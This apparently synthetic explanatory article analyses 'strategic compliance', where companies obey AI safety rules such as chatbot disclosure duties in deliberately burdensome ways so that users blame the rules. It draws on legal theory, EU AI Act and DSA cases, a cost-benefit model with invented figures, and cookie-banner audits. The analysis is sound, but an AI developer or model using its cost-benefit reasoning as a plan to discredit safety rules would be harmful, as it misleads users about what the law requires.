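# Strategic Compliance Designed to Discredit AI Safety Rules Among Users

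## What does it mean to obey a rule in order to discredit it?

In strategic compliance, a company obeys a rule in a way that is lawful, or arguably lawful, but designed to put an avoidable, visible burden on its users and make them blame the rule for it. People often call this malicious compliance, a broader term for obeying any instruction in a way meant to cause harm or embarrassment. This is relevant to AI because some governments now require AI developers to do things that users can see, such as labelling a chatbot as a chatbot, and the developers largely choose how those things look.

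Suppose a law requires every chatbot to disclose that it is an AI once per conversation. One company prints the notice above every reply, with the words "required by law". A user who asks for a soup recipe and then asks six follow-up questions sees the notice seven times. The company has broken no law, since the statute doesn't forbid repetition. But the user, who has never read the statute, has no way of knowing that it required only one of those notices and that the company chose to add the other six.

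### The five conditions

Conduct of this kind amounts to strategic compliance when it meets five conditions:

- Formal compliance: the conduct satisfies the text of the rule, or the company has a respectable argument that it does.
- Visible cost: users notice what the compliance costs them in time, money, quality or access.
- Avoidable burden: a feasible and equally lawful design would have spared users some or all of that cost.
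- Blame on the rule: the company presents the cost as the rule's doing.
- Hostile aim: the company wants the resulting annoyance to help weaken or repeal the rule.

The facts of the chatbot case establish every part of strategic compliance except the aim of discrediting the rule. This matters because several more familiar kinds of conduct lack only one of those parts.

A company that evades the law by leaving out a required notice, trusting that no inspector will open the app, does not comply even formally, and it has every reason to keep users from noticing. In symbolic compliance, the company adopts the outward form of obedience, perhaps with a transparency officer and a policy document, but the chatbot works much as before. Users see no added burden that they could blame on the law.

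Over-compliance from caution is harder to distinguish from an attempt to discredit the rule, since the two can look identical on the screen and differ only in aim. Suppose the statute does not define "conversation", and the company's lawyers cannot say whether a new one begins when a user comes back after lunch. Its engineers find it simpler to attach the notice to every reply than to track sessions. The company could be fined for leaving out a notice, while adding an extra one costs it almost nothing. The staff add "required by law" because they believe it.

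A company that honestly reports a burden it could not avoid is engaging in ordinary political speech. Suppose a law requires a chatbot to check each user's age against an identity document, and no easier method would comply. The company may tell users that the law causes the delay, and add that it thinks the law is foolish and is lobbying against it. A definition of strategic compliance that included this would treat criticism of regulation as sabotage.

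The company's aim is the only one of the five conditions hidden from outsiders. They can compare the notice with the statute, time the delay, read the wording and look at how competitors solved the same problem. They can therefore often show that a company imposed an avoidable burden and blamed the law for it, but not why it did so. That finding is still useful, because users who blame the law for a burden the company added are mistaken, whatever the company intended.

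### Creative compliance and legal endogeneity

Much of the theory behind these distinctions comes from research on tax and company accounts. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint work with Christopher Whelan, to describe how people respond to a tax bill. Some pay willingly, some pay and complain, and some cheat. Those with money and good advice can also restructure their affairs so that the law as worded no longer applies to them. McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating the policy behind it. People who do this look for gaps in the law, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and above all rigid definitions and thresholds.

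Precise rules encourage the practice because they show exactly where an obligation ends. Britain once charged national insurance, a payroll contribution, on wages but not on shares, so financial firms began to pay part of their employees' salaries in shares. Lawmakers extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The firms then switched to fine wine, which has a clear price and sells quickly but is not traded on such an exchange.

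McBarnet and Whelan's favourite example is the "orphan subsidiary". Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. So A would set up B with two classes of shares in equal amounts, keep one class and place the other with its bank. Each side appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes to the bank's one. A therefore controlled the board's decisions without controlling its composition, and B's losses and borrowings stayed out of A's group accounts.

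Broad principles are of limited help. In 1989 Parliament replaced the narrow test with a wider one based on who actually exercised control, and advisers responded by setting up joint ventures split equally between two parent companies, each of which denied having control. Companies also press regulators for guidance on what a principle means in practice, which gives them new rules to work around. McBarnet concludes that amending the law is not enough while companies and their lawyers treat it as raw material.

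The chatbot company exploits the same gap between a rule's words and its purpose, but with the opposite aim. A tax avoider wants to escape the cost of a rule quietly and would rather lawmakers left it alone, since an amendment might close the gap. A strategic complier adds to the rule's burden, makes sure that people notice, and hopes for an amendment. Precise wording is useful to both, and "once per conversation", for example, sets a minimum but no maximum. McBarnet's work also explains why the condition of formal compliance has to include arguable cases. Nobody knows whether a clever scheme is lawful until a court rules on it, and a company that loses rarely suffers the stigma of fraud.

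Companies also influence what a rule comes to mean. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman and two colleagues made this argument in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999). Their theory, legal endogeneity, holds that the content of the law arises partly inside the organisations it governs. Most scholars had treated law as something that reaches organisations from outside. According to the theory, organisations and their professional advisers devise a rational-looking response to the law, often by imitating legal institutions, as an internal grievance procedure imitates a court. Judges then accept the response as legitimate because it resembles what they know, and the organisations gain legal protection from an arrangement they invented. American employers had adopted grievance procedures in this way, and in 1998 two US Supreme Court decisions accepted such procedures as part of an employer's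 defence in workplace harassment cases. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) adds regulators to the theory, arguing that they and firms together construct the meaning of open-ended terms.

The employers Edelman studied wanted protection from lawsuits and didn't need to make anyone dislike civil-rights law. The loop matters here because few users read statutes. They infer what a law demands from what companies show them, as web users have done with cookie-consent banners. If enough chatbots repeated the disclosure in every reply, users would probably think the law required the repetition, cautious new companies would copy it, and a regulator might in time come to see it as normal. One company's hostile design could then persist in the products of companies that aren't hostile to the law.

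### Exact obedience as protest

In April 1993 members of the National Motorists Association drove along California freeways at 55 miles per hour and enraged the drivers behind them. Fifty-five was the speed limit. The motorists wanted Congress to repeal it, and the highway patrol conceded that it could do little about people who were obeying the law. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen (2015), in *Uncivil Obedience*, open with this episode, which they treat as the mirror image of civil disobedience. (Congress did repeal the limit in 1995, following a fall in the price of oil, so the protest's own effect is unclear.)

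Their definition of uncivil obedience has five elements. The act is deliberate and rests on a sincere view of right and wrong. It communicates criticism of a law or policy. A significant purpose of the act is to change or disrupt that law or policy. It conforms to all applicable law. Finally, its attention to legality provokes people because it departs from the way they expect others to follow the rule. The definition excludes mere evasion and test cases brought in the hope that a court will settle a doubtful point.

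Workers use the method when they work to rule, doing exactly what their instructions require and nothing more. After contract talks at American Airlines failed in 2012, pilots began to log every fault that company policy technically obliged them to report, including glitches they used to clear by restarting a system so that the flight could leave on time. The airline's flights ran late, though the pilots broke no rule. *Creative Compliance in Labour Relations* (2005), based on interviews with senior union officials in Australia, connects the two bodies of theory by classing work-to-rule as a form of creative compliance, alongside the exploitation of loopholes. It describes unions using both against legislation they saw as hostile.

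Bulman-Pozen and Pozen share McBarnet's view of precision, writing that uncivil obedience "thrives on rules". A driver can be certain that going 55 is legal when the limit is 55, however much trouble it causes, but not when the law requires only a reasonable speed. They are more hesitant about including business, because their requirement of conscience excludes narrowly commercial conduct, though it allows self-interest mixed with conviction. The same disclosure notice could therefore count as uncivil obedience or not, depending on why the company prints it. An AI developer that sincerely believes a disclosure rule does harm, and would also save money without it, could qualify.

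There is a serious case that such protest is legitimate. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen think a healthy society should want some of it, above all where the protesters impose little on third parties, where public debate has neglected their criticism, and where the law makes people worse off. Markovits goes further in *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law* (2016). He argues that the state may impose laws on people without their consent only because it confines its demands to rules they can read and understand. If it also expected deference to its purposes or to custom, its power would have no clear limit. On this view, the slow drivers owed other motorists only obedience to the traffic code. Markovits therefore considers them perfectly civil and "uncivil obedience" a contradiction in terms.

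He judges differently when people have bound themselves by agreement. No contract can foresee every contingency, so each side owes the other good faith in filling the gaps. Employees who work to rule simply to extract concessions, without provocation from the employer, exploit those gaps in bad faith. This breaches the contract, which makes them disobedient and therefore uncivil.

A company has obligations to both the state and its users. It can tell the state that it did what the statute required, although an argument based on the freedom and dignity of persons may carry less weight when a corporation makes it. Its contract with users leaves it wide discretion over the interface. If it uses that discretion to make the product worse in order to recruit customers for a political campaign, Markovits's reasoning about contracts suggests a charge of bad faith, even if the statute permits what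 it did.

A more important difference between the motorists and the chatbot company is that the motorists could not lawfully have driven any faster. The delay they caused was the delay that a 55-mile limit causes when everyone obeys it, so their protest gave the public true information, however rudely. By the test of avoidable burden, they were closer to honest reporting than to strategic compliance. The chatbot's six surplus notices are misleading because each attributes to the legislature something it never asked for. The defence of exact obedience therefore covers a company that complies to the letter and complains loudly about the result, but not one that adds a burden and then attributes it to the law.

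Bulman-Pozen and Pozen also have concerns about this kind of protest, which become more serious as the protester becomes more powerful. People who break a law openly usually gain by explaining themselves, while people who follow one subversively may gain by denying that they are protesting at all. Those who follow the law also expect no punishment, so they need less conviction to begin. The tactic is open to the powerful as well as the weak. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen are thinking mainly of public officials here, but an AI developer that can change what millions of people see overnight also has far more power than a handful of drivers protesting a speed limit by obeying it.

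### Malicious semi-compliance under the Digital Services Act

Writing for EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, Ašmane and McNamee (2025) accused large platforms of "malicious semi-compliance" with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the transparency and accountability of online intermediaries. This newer phrase sounds like a synonym for strategic compliance, but it refers to different conduct, which aims for a legal grey zone and keeps up the appearance of obedience while creating extra work for regulators and non-governmental organisations.

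One of their examples does burden users directly. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation feed that is not based on profiling the user. Instagram had such a feed, but Android users had to go through several menus to find it. They could not reach their direct messages without switching back, and the app restored the personalised feed every time they opened it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Instagram's owner, Meta, and a Dutch court found that Meta had breached the Act. Audits of Meta's 2024 risk assessment had not flagged the same features. This is roughly what we would expect from Edelman's theory, since a company's own version of compliance had gained professional approval before a court examined it.

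The nuisance in this case steered people away from an option that the law had given them. Ašmane and McNamee report no attempt by Meta to blame the Act for it, and a user who gave up would have gone back to the profiled feed, perhaps without learning that the alternative existed because of the law. Nor was Meta formally complying once the court had ruled. Their account of Facebook's and Instagram's tools for reporting illegal content shows a similar pattern. According to preliminary findings by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, these tools put unnecessary steps in the user's way. Ašmane and McNamee add that when users end up reporting a crime as a mere breach of the platform's terms, the published moderation statistics mislead everyone who relies on them.

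Semi-compliance mostly burdens regulators, researchers and litigants, who have to find out what the platform is really doing and prove it. Bits of Freedom had to spend its own money and staff time to obtain a feed that the Act already required. Semi-compliance works best when the public hardly notices the rule, whereas strategic compliance depends on the public noticing it constantly.

### The AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the duties that users notice

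Most AI disputes that involve a charge of strategic compliance arise under two EU laws. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring and credit. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate obligations, which are heavier for the most capable models.

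Article 50 of the Act contains the duties to mark and disclose. Providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, with some exceptions. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. People must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction or exposure. Like the invented statute, Article 50 sets a deadline for the first notice but does not limit how many can follow.

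The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, is a competition law for the largest digital platforms. The European Commission designates companies such as Apple, Alphabet and Meta as "gatekeepers" for particular services. Among other duties, a gatekeeper must let rival products work with features of its operating system and may not rank its own services above those of competitors. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and more for repeat offences. Although the DMA is not a law about AI, it can affect how, and whether, a company launches an AI product in Europe, because an assistant built into a phone depends on the phone's operating system.

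Only duties that users notice are of much use to a strategic complier. Disclosure notices and visible labels appear on the screen, where the company controls their size, frequency and wording. Age checks, which come mostly from child-protection laws, delay people before they can start. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon may train the model to refuse certain requests, but the developer will also have its own reasons for making the model refuse others, so users cannot tell whether the law or company policy caused a refusal. Machine-readable marking can be invisible to users. A text watermark, such as the one on the output of Anthropic's model Claude that became controversial in 2026, is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see, so they form their opinion of it from announcements, detectors and each other.

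Other duties are invisible to users. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. This work may cost a developer far more than adding a line of text above a reply, but it doesn't annoy users. A company that resents the work can still make users notice it by delaying a product and blaming the paperwork.

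## When would it pay a company to make a rule unpleasant for its users?

A company that makes its own product worse gives something up, so it needs to expect more in return. The return is a better chance that lawmakers will repeal the rule. Against that, the company may lose customers and pay fines. As a simple model:

- Gain = (added chance of repeal) × (value of repeal to the company)
- Loss = (profit lost when customers leave) + (expected penalties)

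The larger the share of users who blame the rule for what annoys them, the more this tactic raises the chance of repeal. If they blame the company instead, it has made its product worse without making repeal more likely. The same reasoning applies to smaller gains, such as a delay or softer guidance, though these are worth less to the company.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Repeal of a rule would be worth $100m to an AI developer. If the developer made the rule unpleasant and every user blamed the rule, the chance of repeal would rise by 10 percentage points. Only half of them do, so it rises by 5 points, which is worth $5m. Other users switch to a competitor, which costs the developer $4m. There is also a 4 per cent chance that a court will reject the developer's reading of the law and fine it $30m, an expected cost of $1.2m. Making the rule unpleasant therefore has an expected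 loss of $0.2m, so the developer would do better to comply quietly.

Now suppose every rival chatbot has the same burden. Users have little reason to switch, so lost customers cost the developer only $1m, and it gains $2.8m overall.

| Illustrative figures | Only this company adds the burden | All rivals carry it too |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the added chance of repeal | $5m | $5m |
| Lost customers | $4m | $1m |
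| Expected fines | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Net result | −$0.2m | +$2.8m |
| Share of users who must blame the rule for the company to break even | 52% | 22% |

The 10 points is the least certain of these numbers. Nobody has measured how much angry users affect whether a law survives, but economists have measured the effect of lobbying. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, analysed all the federal energy legislation before one US Congress. According to Kang's slides, *Lobbying for Power*, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing interests cancelled each other out. It still returned more than 130 per cent on average, because a single policy can be worth so much to an energy company. If user anger had an effect that small, repeal would have to be worth $10.4bn for the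 lone developer to break even.

Much larger effects are possible on a single bill. Ashwin Rode of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, estimates that lobbying cut the chance of passing the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009–10 by up to 12 percentage points. The 10 points in the example are close to that upper estimate, which covers all the lobbying on one fiercely contested bill. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that Rode's research also found diminishing returns to lobbying. If returns also diminish for pressure from angry users, a company that already lobbies heavily would gain less from adding a burden.

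### Monopolies, rivals and free riding

The right-hand column also applies to a monopolist, even without any help from competitors, because its users have nowhere else to go. But they may turn against the company. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, point out that people who depend on a single electricity supplier usually want the state to keep it in check. They argue that the largest technology platforms are different because users value the convenience so highly that they side with the company against regulators. In their account, market power is necessary for this kind of influence but not sufficient. A monopolist that makes its service less convenient loses some of the goodwill the tactic depends on.

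In a competitive market the companies have a free-rider problem, because repeal benefits all of them, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Suppose five equal firms share the market, and repeal is worth $100m to each. If all five add the burden, the chance of repeal rises by 5 percentage points and each firm nets the $2.8m in the table. If one firm then dropped the burden, the increase would fall to 4 points, but that would still be worth $4m to the firm, at no cost. It might also pick up its rivals' annoyed customers. No firm wants to go first either, since a single firm would add only 1 point, worth $1m to itself, at a cost of $5.2m.

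An explicit agreement to make everyone's product worse would solve this problem, but it would probably break competition law. Companies can reach the same result without one by copying one another's designs or following a template from a trade association.

Article 50 of the AI Act also binds a chatbot developer's competitors, so turning users against the rule would help them too. Some of the DMA's duties, by contrast, concern one gatekeeper's operating system. That company would keep most of the benefit if the duty disappeared, so it has more reason to act alone.

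### Do users notice the cost?

Users can't blame a rule for a drawback they haven't noticed, and people overlook even costs they know about. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran an experiment in a Californian supermarket whose shelf prices left out a 7.375 per cent sales tax that was added at the till. For three weeks in 2006, they put a second tag under the price of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the total with tax. The tags didn't change the prices shoppers paid, but sales of those products fell by about 8 per cent compared with untagged products in the same aisle and with toiletries in two similar stores.

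A price rise the size of the tax would normally cut demand for goods like these by about 7 to 11 per cent. Most shoppers had therefore been ignoring the tax, although they knew about it. In a survey, the median shopper correctly identified the tax status of seven out of eight products. The unfamiliar tags may have put some people off, so Chetty and colleagues also compared beer consumption across US states between 1970 and 2003. Rises in excise tax, which is included in the shelf price, reduced consumption roughly ten times as much as similar rises in sales tax.

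Making a hidden burden bigger may not be enough to get it noticed. For *Raising the Stakes*, Feldman, Goldin and Homonoff (2017) ran a laboratory shopping experiment with real money and found no evidence that people became more attentive as the tax rate rose. This suggests that the design of the screen matters more to a strategic complier than the size of the burden. But the supermarket tags also reduced sales, so a company that makes a burden more visible should expect both the gain and the loss in the model to rise.

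There is some evidence that visible costs also change politics. *The Hated Property Tax* (Cabral and Hoxby, 2012) studies American homeowners, most of whom pay property tax in one or two large cheques a year. About half of those with mortgages instead pay through their lender, an arrangement called tax escrow, and have a much less accurate idea of what they pay. To isolate the effect of visibility, Cabral and Hoxby used differences in escrow use that came from the business of banks based mainly outside the area. They found that property tax rates tend to be higher where escrow is more common and the tax is therefore less visible, a result Brunner, Simonsen and Ross also describe.

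Americans say they dislike the property tax more than any other tax, but also that government spends the revenue from it best. People can value what a policy achieves and still resent how they encounter it, so a safety rule's usefulness may not be enough to keep users' support.

### Whom do they blame?

The best test of the next link is *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021), a study of whom people blame for car plant closures. In the summer of 2020, almost 6,000 people in the United States and Canada were shown a news report about General Motors closing plants. The basic version gave no cause beyond the company's plan to save $6bn. Of its readers, 41 per cent blamed GM's management, 32 per cent blamed government policies and the rest blamed something else.

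Other participants read the same report with an explanation added. When the explanation was the cost of new tariffs on steel and aluminium, the share blaming the government rose by 27 points and the share blaming GM fell by 18. The opposite explanation, that lower tariffs had let in foreign competition, also moved blame towards the government, by 16 points, and away from GM, by 7. So readers accepted either explanation about trade policy. Blaming the pandemic reduced the share blaming GM by 12 points without raising the share blaming the government.

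Views on policy changed far less. The report about costly tariffs raised support for lower trade barriers by about 5 per cent, and the report about foreign competition reduced it by about 3 per cent. In terms of the model, a company may easily get half of users to blame a rule but struggle to turn that blame into pressure for repeal. The experiment probably also overstates the tactic's effect, because nobody in it disputed the explanation, whereas a regulator could reply that the company had a better way to comply.

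Research on itemised surcharges is closer to the everyday experience of using a product. *Shifting the Blame* (Pallas, Bolton and Lobschat, 2018) reports a study in which 153 people imagined that a flight had gone up from $300 to $345. They blamed the airline less when the offer listed a $45 airport fee separately (an average score of 3.75) than when it showed only the total (4.89). Mentioning the fee in a note beside the total made no difference. Similarly, a notice on the screen is likely to shift more blame to a safety rule than a paragraph in the terms of service would.

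Two further experiments showed limits to this effect. One, with 272 people, added a $25 fee to the price of a rental car. When the train station charged the fee permanently, people blamed the rental company less than when they saw only a total price. A temporary station fee did not reduce blame. The other experiment, with 182 people, added a $15 fee to the price of a flight. People blamed the airline least when the airport charged the fee and had used it to halve waiting times. An airport fee that had cut waiting times by only 5 per cent barely reduced blame. In both experiments, a fee the company itself imposed drew more blame than a plain price rise, however long it would last and whatever it paid for.

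A company that wants to discredit a rule is best protected from blame when the rule is permanent and has obvious benefits, but users who see those benefits have less reason to want it repealed. If the company persuades them that the rule is pointless, they may ask why it is passing the burden on to them. Penn State's *In the surcharge blame game, companies tend to finish last* likewise concludes that customers who doubt an outside fee or dislike its purpose may still blame the firm. Pallas and colleagues also found that when a bill contained both an outside charge and one of the company's own, the company's charge dominated and largely cancelled the protection. A chatbot with one required notice and six voluntary ones would be in the same position once users learned which notices were voluntary.

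A charge for a good cause can backfire in another way. In *Price Partitioning of Socio-Moral Surcharges*, Goenka and Bagchi (2025) found that when firms separately listed mandatory charges for things like carbon offsets and living wages, customers often thought the firm was dodging its own responsibility. Users might react the same way to an AI developer that presents child safety or honest labelling as a burden imposed by someone else.

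None of these surcharge experiments measured whether people blamed the government more. Vicki Morwitz, a marketing professor, tested this in two experiments on tariffs with more than 1,500 American adults. When a bill itemised the tariff, people were more likely to blame the government than the retailer or the economy. But they also thought the price less fair and were less willing to buy, even though the total was the same, according to a Columbia Business School summary. Supporters of President Trump were less likely to blame the government for the tariffs, so political loyalty probably limits how many users a company can persuade to blame the government.

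Surveys outside the laboratory are less encouraging for companies. Morning Consult (2025), a polling firm, tested three ways to announce a tariff increase and found that people considered a line on the receipt the least transparent and the most like an excuse to raise prices. In an April 2025 Harris poll, reported by The Washington Times (2025), 63 per cent of consumers said businesses were using the economy as an excuse for higher prices. Many users will start out suspicious of the company that shows them the cost.

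Governments can also retaliate, and the model's expected penalties should include that risk. In April 2025, after reports that Amazon might show the cost of tariffs at checkout, the White House press secretary called the idea "a hostile and political act", according to the Washington Examiner's *Let them eat tariffs*. Amazon dropped the idea, although the display would have been legal and might have been accurate.

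No published experiment appears to have tested whom users blame when a rule about AI makes a product slower, more expensive or more annoying. Researchers have studied blame for harm done by AI. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), for example, covers blame judgments of a hiring system, its developer and its user, and in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. Neither study included a regulator among those who could be blamed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people chose between proposed AI regulations that differed in their purpose, who wrote them and whether they were national or international, but not in the burden they would place on users. OpenAI's survey of its users about a text watermark helps show how many might leave, but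 not whom they would blame.

Public support for AI regulation is generally high but conditional, according to the research reviewed in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), and few people know much about laws such as the AI Act. That support should make users slower to turn against a rule, though their lack of knowledge should have the opposite effect.

### Threats before enactment

A company can also use its users' annoyance before a rule exists. It can tell lawmakers that if a bill passes, it will have to slow the product down, charge for it or withdraw a feature. If avoiding the rule is worth $100m, a threat that lowers the chance of enactment by 5 percentage points is worth $5m, the same as a burden that raises the chance of repeal by 5 points. But the threat costs much less than the burden, because while the bill is pending, users still have the product they like and the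 company has no rule to break.

The threat hurts the company only if lawmakers pass the bill anyway, because it must then carry out the threat or lose credibility in the next dispute. On the table's figures, a lone developer would lose $0.2m by going ahead, so lawmakers have reason to doubt it. They have reason to take a whole industry more seriously, since each firm would gain by going ahead if the others did too. A lone developer might still accept the small loss to make its next threat more convincing.

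Sometimes the company doesn't need to say anything. Culpepper and Thelen argue that large platforms influence politicians mostly in advance, because politicians don't want to be responsible for taking away something that voters use every day. Politicians defer less when users see that their interests differ from the company's, or when an issue makes users think as citizens rather than as consumers. By that reasoning, a company would find it harder to mobilise users against a rule on election deepfakes than against one that slows down a shopping assistant.

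Successful threats are hard to study because they leave no law or burden to examine. In an article for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) suggests that the mere presence of groups that can advertise and mobilise the public might keep some policies off the agenda, but leaves the question to future research.

Lawmakers know that companies exaggerate, so they treat every objection as an opening bid and discount it, the technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *When tech says 'no'*. He distinguishes companies that merely dislike a proposal from those that foresee serious harm and those that cannot do what it demands. Canada's government wrongly took Google and Meta's threat to block news for a bluff. By contrast, EU lawmakers listened when the industry warned that an early draft of the DMA would open messaging apps to spammers and intelligence agencies. Such a warning is the advance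 version of strategic compliance only if the company knows a less painful way to comply and does not disclose it.

Regulators also make threats, and *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes how officials get companies to change their behaviour by hinting at new or stricter rules, often in private. Companies often concede something early so that officials lose interest in legislating. An AI developer that threatens to degrade its product therefore risks provoking a harsher bill. If the two sides settle in private, the public may never learn what either threatened.

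### Companies that support regulation

A company that publicly backs regulation usually has less to gain from making it unpopular. It may already comply cheaply, or want the law to restrain less careful competitors. Suppose repeal is worth $20m to it instead of $100m. If half of users blame the rule, the gain is $1m, which is less than the $2.2m cost even when every rival carries the same burden. If the company would be worse off without the rule, the gain is negative.

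A company that has asked for regulation will find it harder to blame a rule for the burden on users, because those who remember its request may treat the burden as the company's own choice. The surcharge experiments suggest that a company fares worst when users see it that way. But a developer can sincerely campaign for safety testing and still want to be rid of a labelling requirement, so the model depends on what the company would gain from losing that one requirement, not on its support for regulation in general.

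## What did audits of cookie consent banners find?

A consent banner is the notice on a website that asks permission to store cookies or track the visitor. Banners annoy many people. Researchers have catalogued thousands of designs, clicked through banners with automated browsers and tested different versions on real visitors. Their work shows how companies made a privacy rule burdensome for users and gives some evidence about why.

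### What does the law require?

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites. Under Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, a website must give clear information and get consent before it stores or reads anything on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for.

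The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, requires this consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a clear action. Pre-ticked boxes and continued browsing therefore do not count. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Some details of the rules are less clear. The British regulator's 2019 guidance treated a banner as unlawful if it had no reject option or hid it behind a "more information" link. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's regulator, by contrast, has said that a visitor's first action on a site may never be to refuse.

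A site that does not track its visitors needs no consent banner, though it must still explain the cookies it uses. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) found that a growing number of sites had removed other companies' trackers altogether. On most other sites, the banner is there because the owner has decided to track visitors, usually to sell advertising or measure the audience.

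### The first audits, 2018 to 2020

Most early banners gave visitors no real choice. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined a random sample of 1,000 banners collected in August 2018 from the most popular websites in each EU country. More than a quarter only stated that the site used cookies, and another 68 per cent had only a confirmation button, such as "OK". Only 42 of the 1,000 let visitors refuse or choose on the banner itself. Over half steered people towards accepting, for instance by highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance.

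The team then ran experiments on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. When they varied the banner's position, 2.9 per cent of visitors responded to a thin bar at the top of the screen, compared with 37.1 per cent for a box at the bottom left. In a follow-up survey, six people said they had clicked because the notice kept them from reading the page.

Another of the experiments tested the effect of ticking boxes in advance. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results, giving acceptance rates of 0.16 per cent when the boxes started empty and 83.55 per cent when they started ticked. The experiment covered a single site, and most of its visitors left within ten seconds, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But an effect this large means a site's acceptance rate can depend far more on the banner than on what visitors want.

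Nouwens and colleagues also carried out an audit of their own. Many websites get their banner from a consent management platform, a company that supplies a ready-made design for the owner to adapt. In September 2019, the team collected the banners that five such companies supplied to 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. They checked each one against three minimum conditions:

- Visitors consent through a deliberate act, such as clicking a button.
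- Refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box comes pre-ticked.

Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met all three. Half had no button for refusing everything, and only 12.6 per cent made refusing as easy as accepting. None put the accept button on a second page. Visitors who wanted to know which companies would receive their data typically found more than 300 names. Where a site described those companies, the descriptions took about half an hour to read on average.

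The researchers tested how such designs changed people's answers by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing a detailed list of purposes or companies on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points.

Afterwards, 25 of the participants said their answers did not match the privacy settings they would ideally have chosen. They most often blamed the design of the pop-ups, which they said got in the way and appeared too often. Some described what researchers call consent fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop thinking about them. Most participants were young and university-educated, so they were probably better than the average user at dealing with banners.

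Jha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of more than 20 million responses to banners from one consent platform, illow.io. Fewer than 40 per cent of people accepted when they could refuse with one click, compared with about 90 per cent when refusing took more than one. The researchers compared different countries and periods instead of assigning banners at random, and two of them work for the platform. Even so, the figures suggest that a website can get far more people to accept by making refusal difficult.

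Some violations were invisible to users. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined the consent signals that banners sent to advertising companies. According to Nouwens and colleagues, citing a preprint of the work, 12.3 per cent of 1,426 sites signalled consent before the visitor had made a choice. A closer review of 560 sites found at least one violation on 54 per cent of them. In 7.7 per cent of cases, the banner ignored the user's submitted choice.

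### Banners in 2024 to 2026

Refusing cookies has since become easier, though most banners still lack a reject option. Dimova and colleagues tracked changes in cookie banners using archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. On the 2,479 sites where they found a banner throughout, the share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94 per cent in September 2018 to 30.66 per cent in September 2024. Their method missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

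Withdrawing consent is often harder than giving it, and often has little effect. For *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2025) visited the world's 200 most popular websites from inside the EU in 2024 and could assess 158. About a fifth sent people somewhere other than the site's own consent settings, such as the browser's settings or an email address. On another fifth, finding the option took two or more steps. Of the 120 sites where the researchers compared cookies, 69 left advertising or analytics cookies in place after withdrawal. The researchers also examined 281 sites that used consent platforms, including 56 from the same top 200. On 101 of the 281, they saw no sign that the site had told other companies about the withdrawal.

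The most recent large audit is *When the Abyss Looks Back*, in which Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) ran automated checks on 14,000 sites between January and October 2025. Their EU sample contained 838 banners:

- 61 per cent required more clicks to refuse than to accept, or offered no way to refuse.
- 44 per cent of the sites set cookies before the visitor had chosen.
- 23 per cent set cookies after the visitor had refused.
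- 42 per cent gave no way to withdraw consent that the software could find.
- 8 per cent asked for money from people who refused.

The 23 per cent figure may be too high, because the rule for cookies after a refusal did not clearly exclude essential cookies, which need no consent. The software also recorded no banners that hid the reject option on a second page, which is hard to reconcile with the 61 per cent figure. The 61 per cent figure is probably more reliable, because the software's click counts matched those of human reviewers in 97 per cent of cases.

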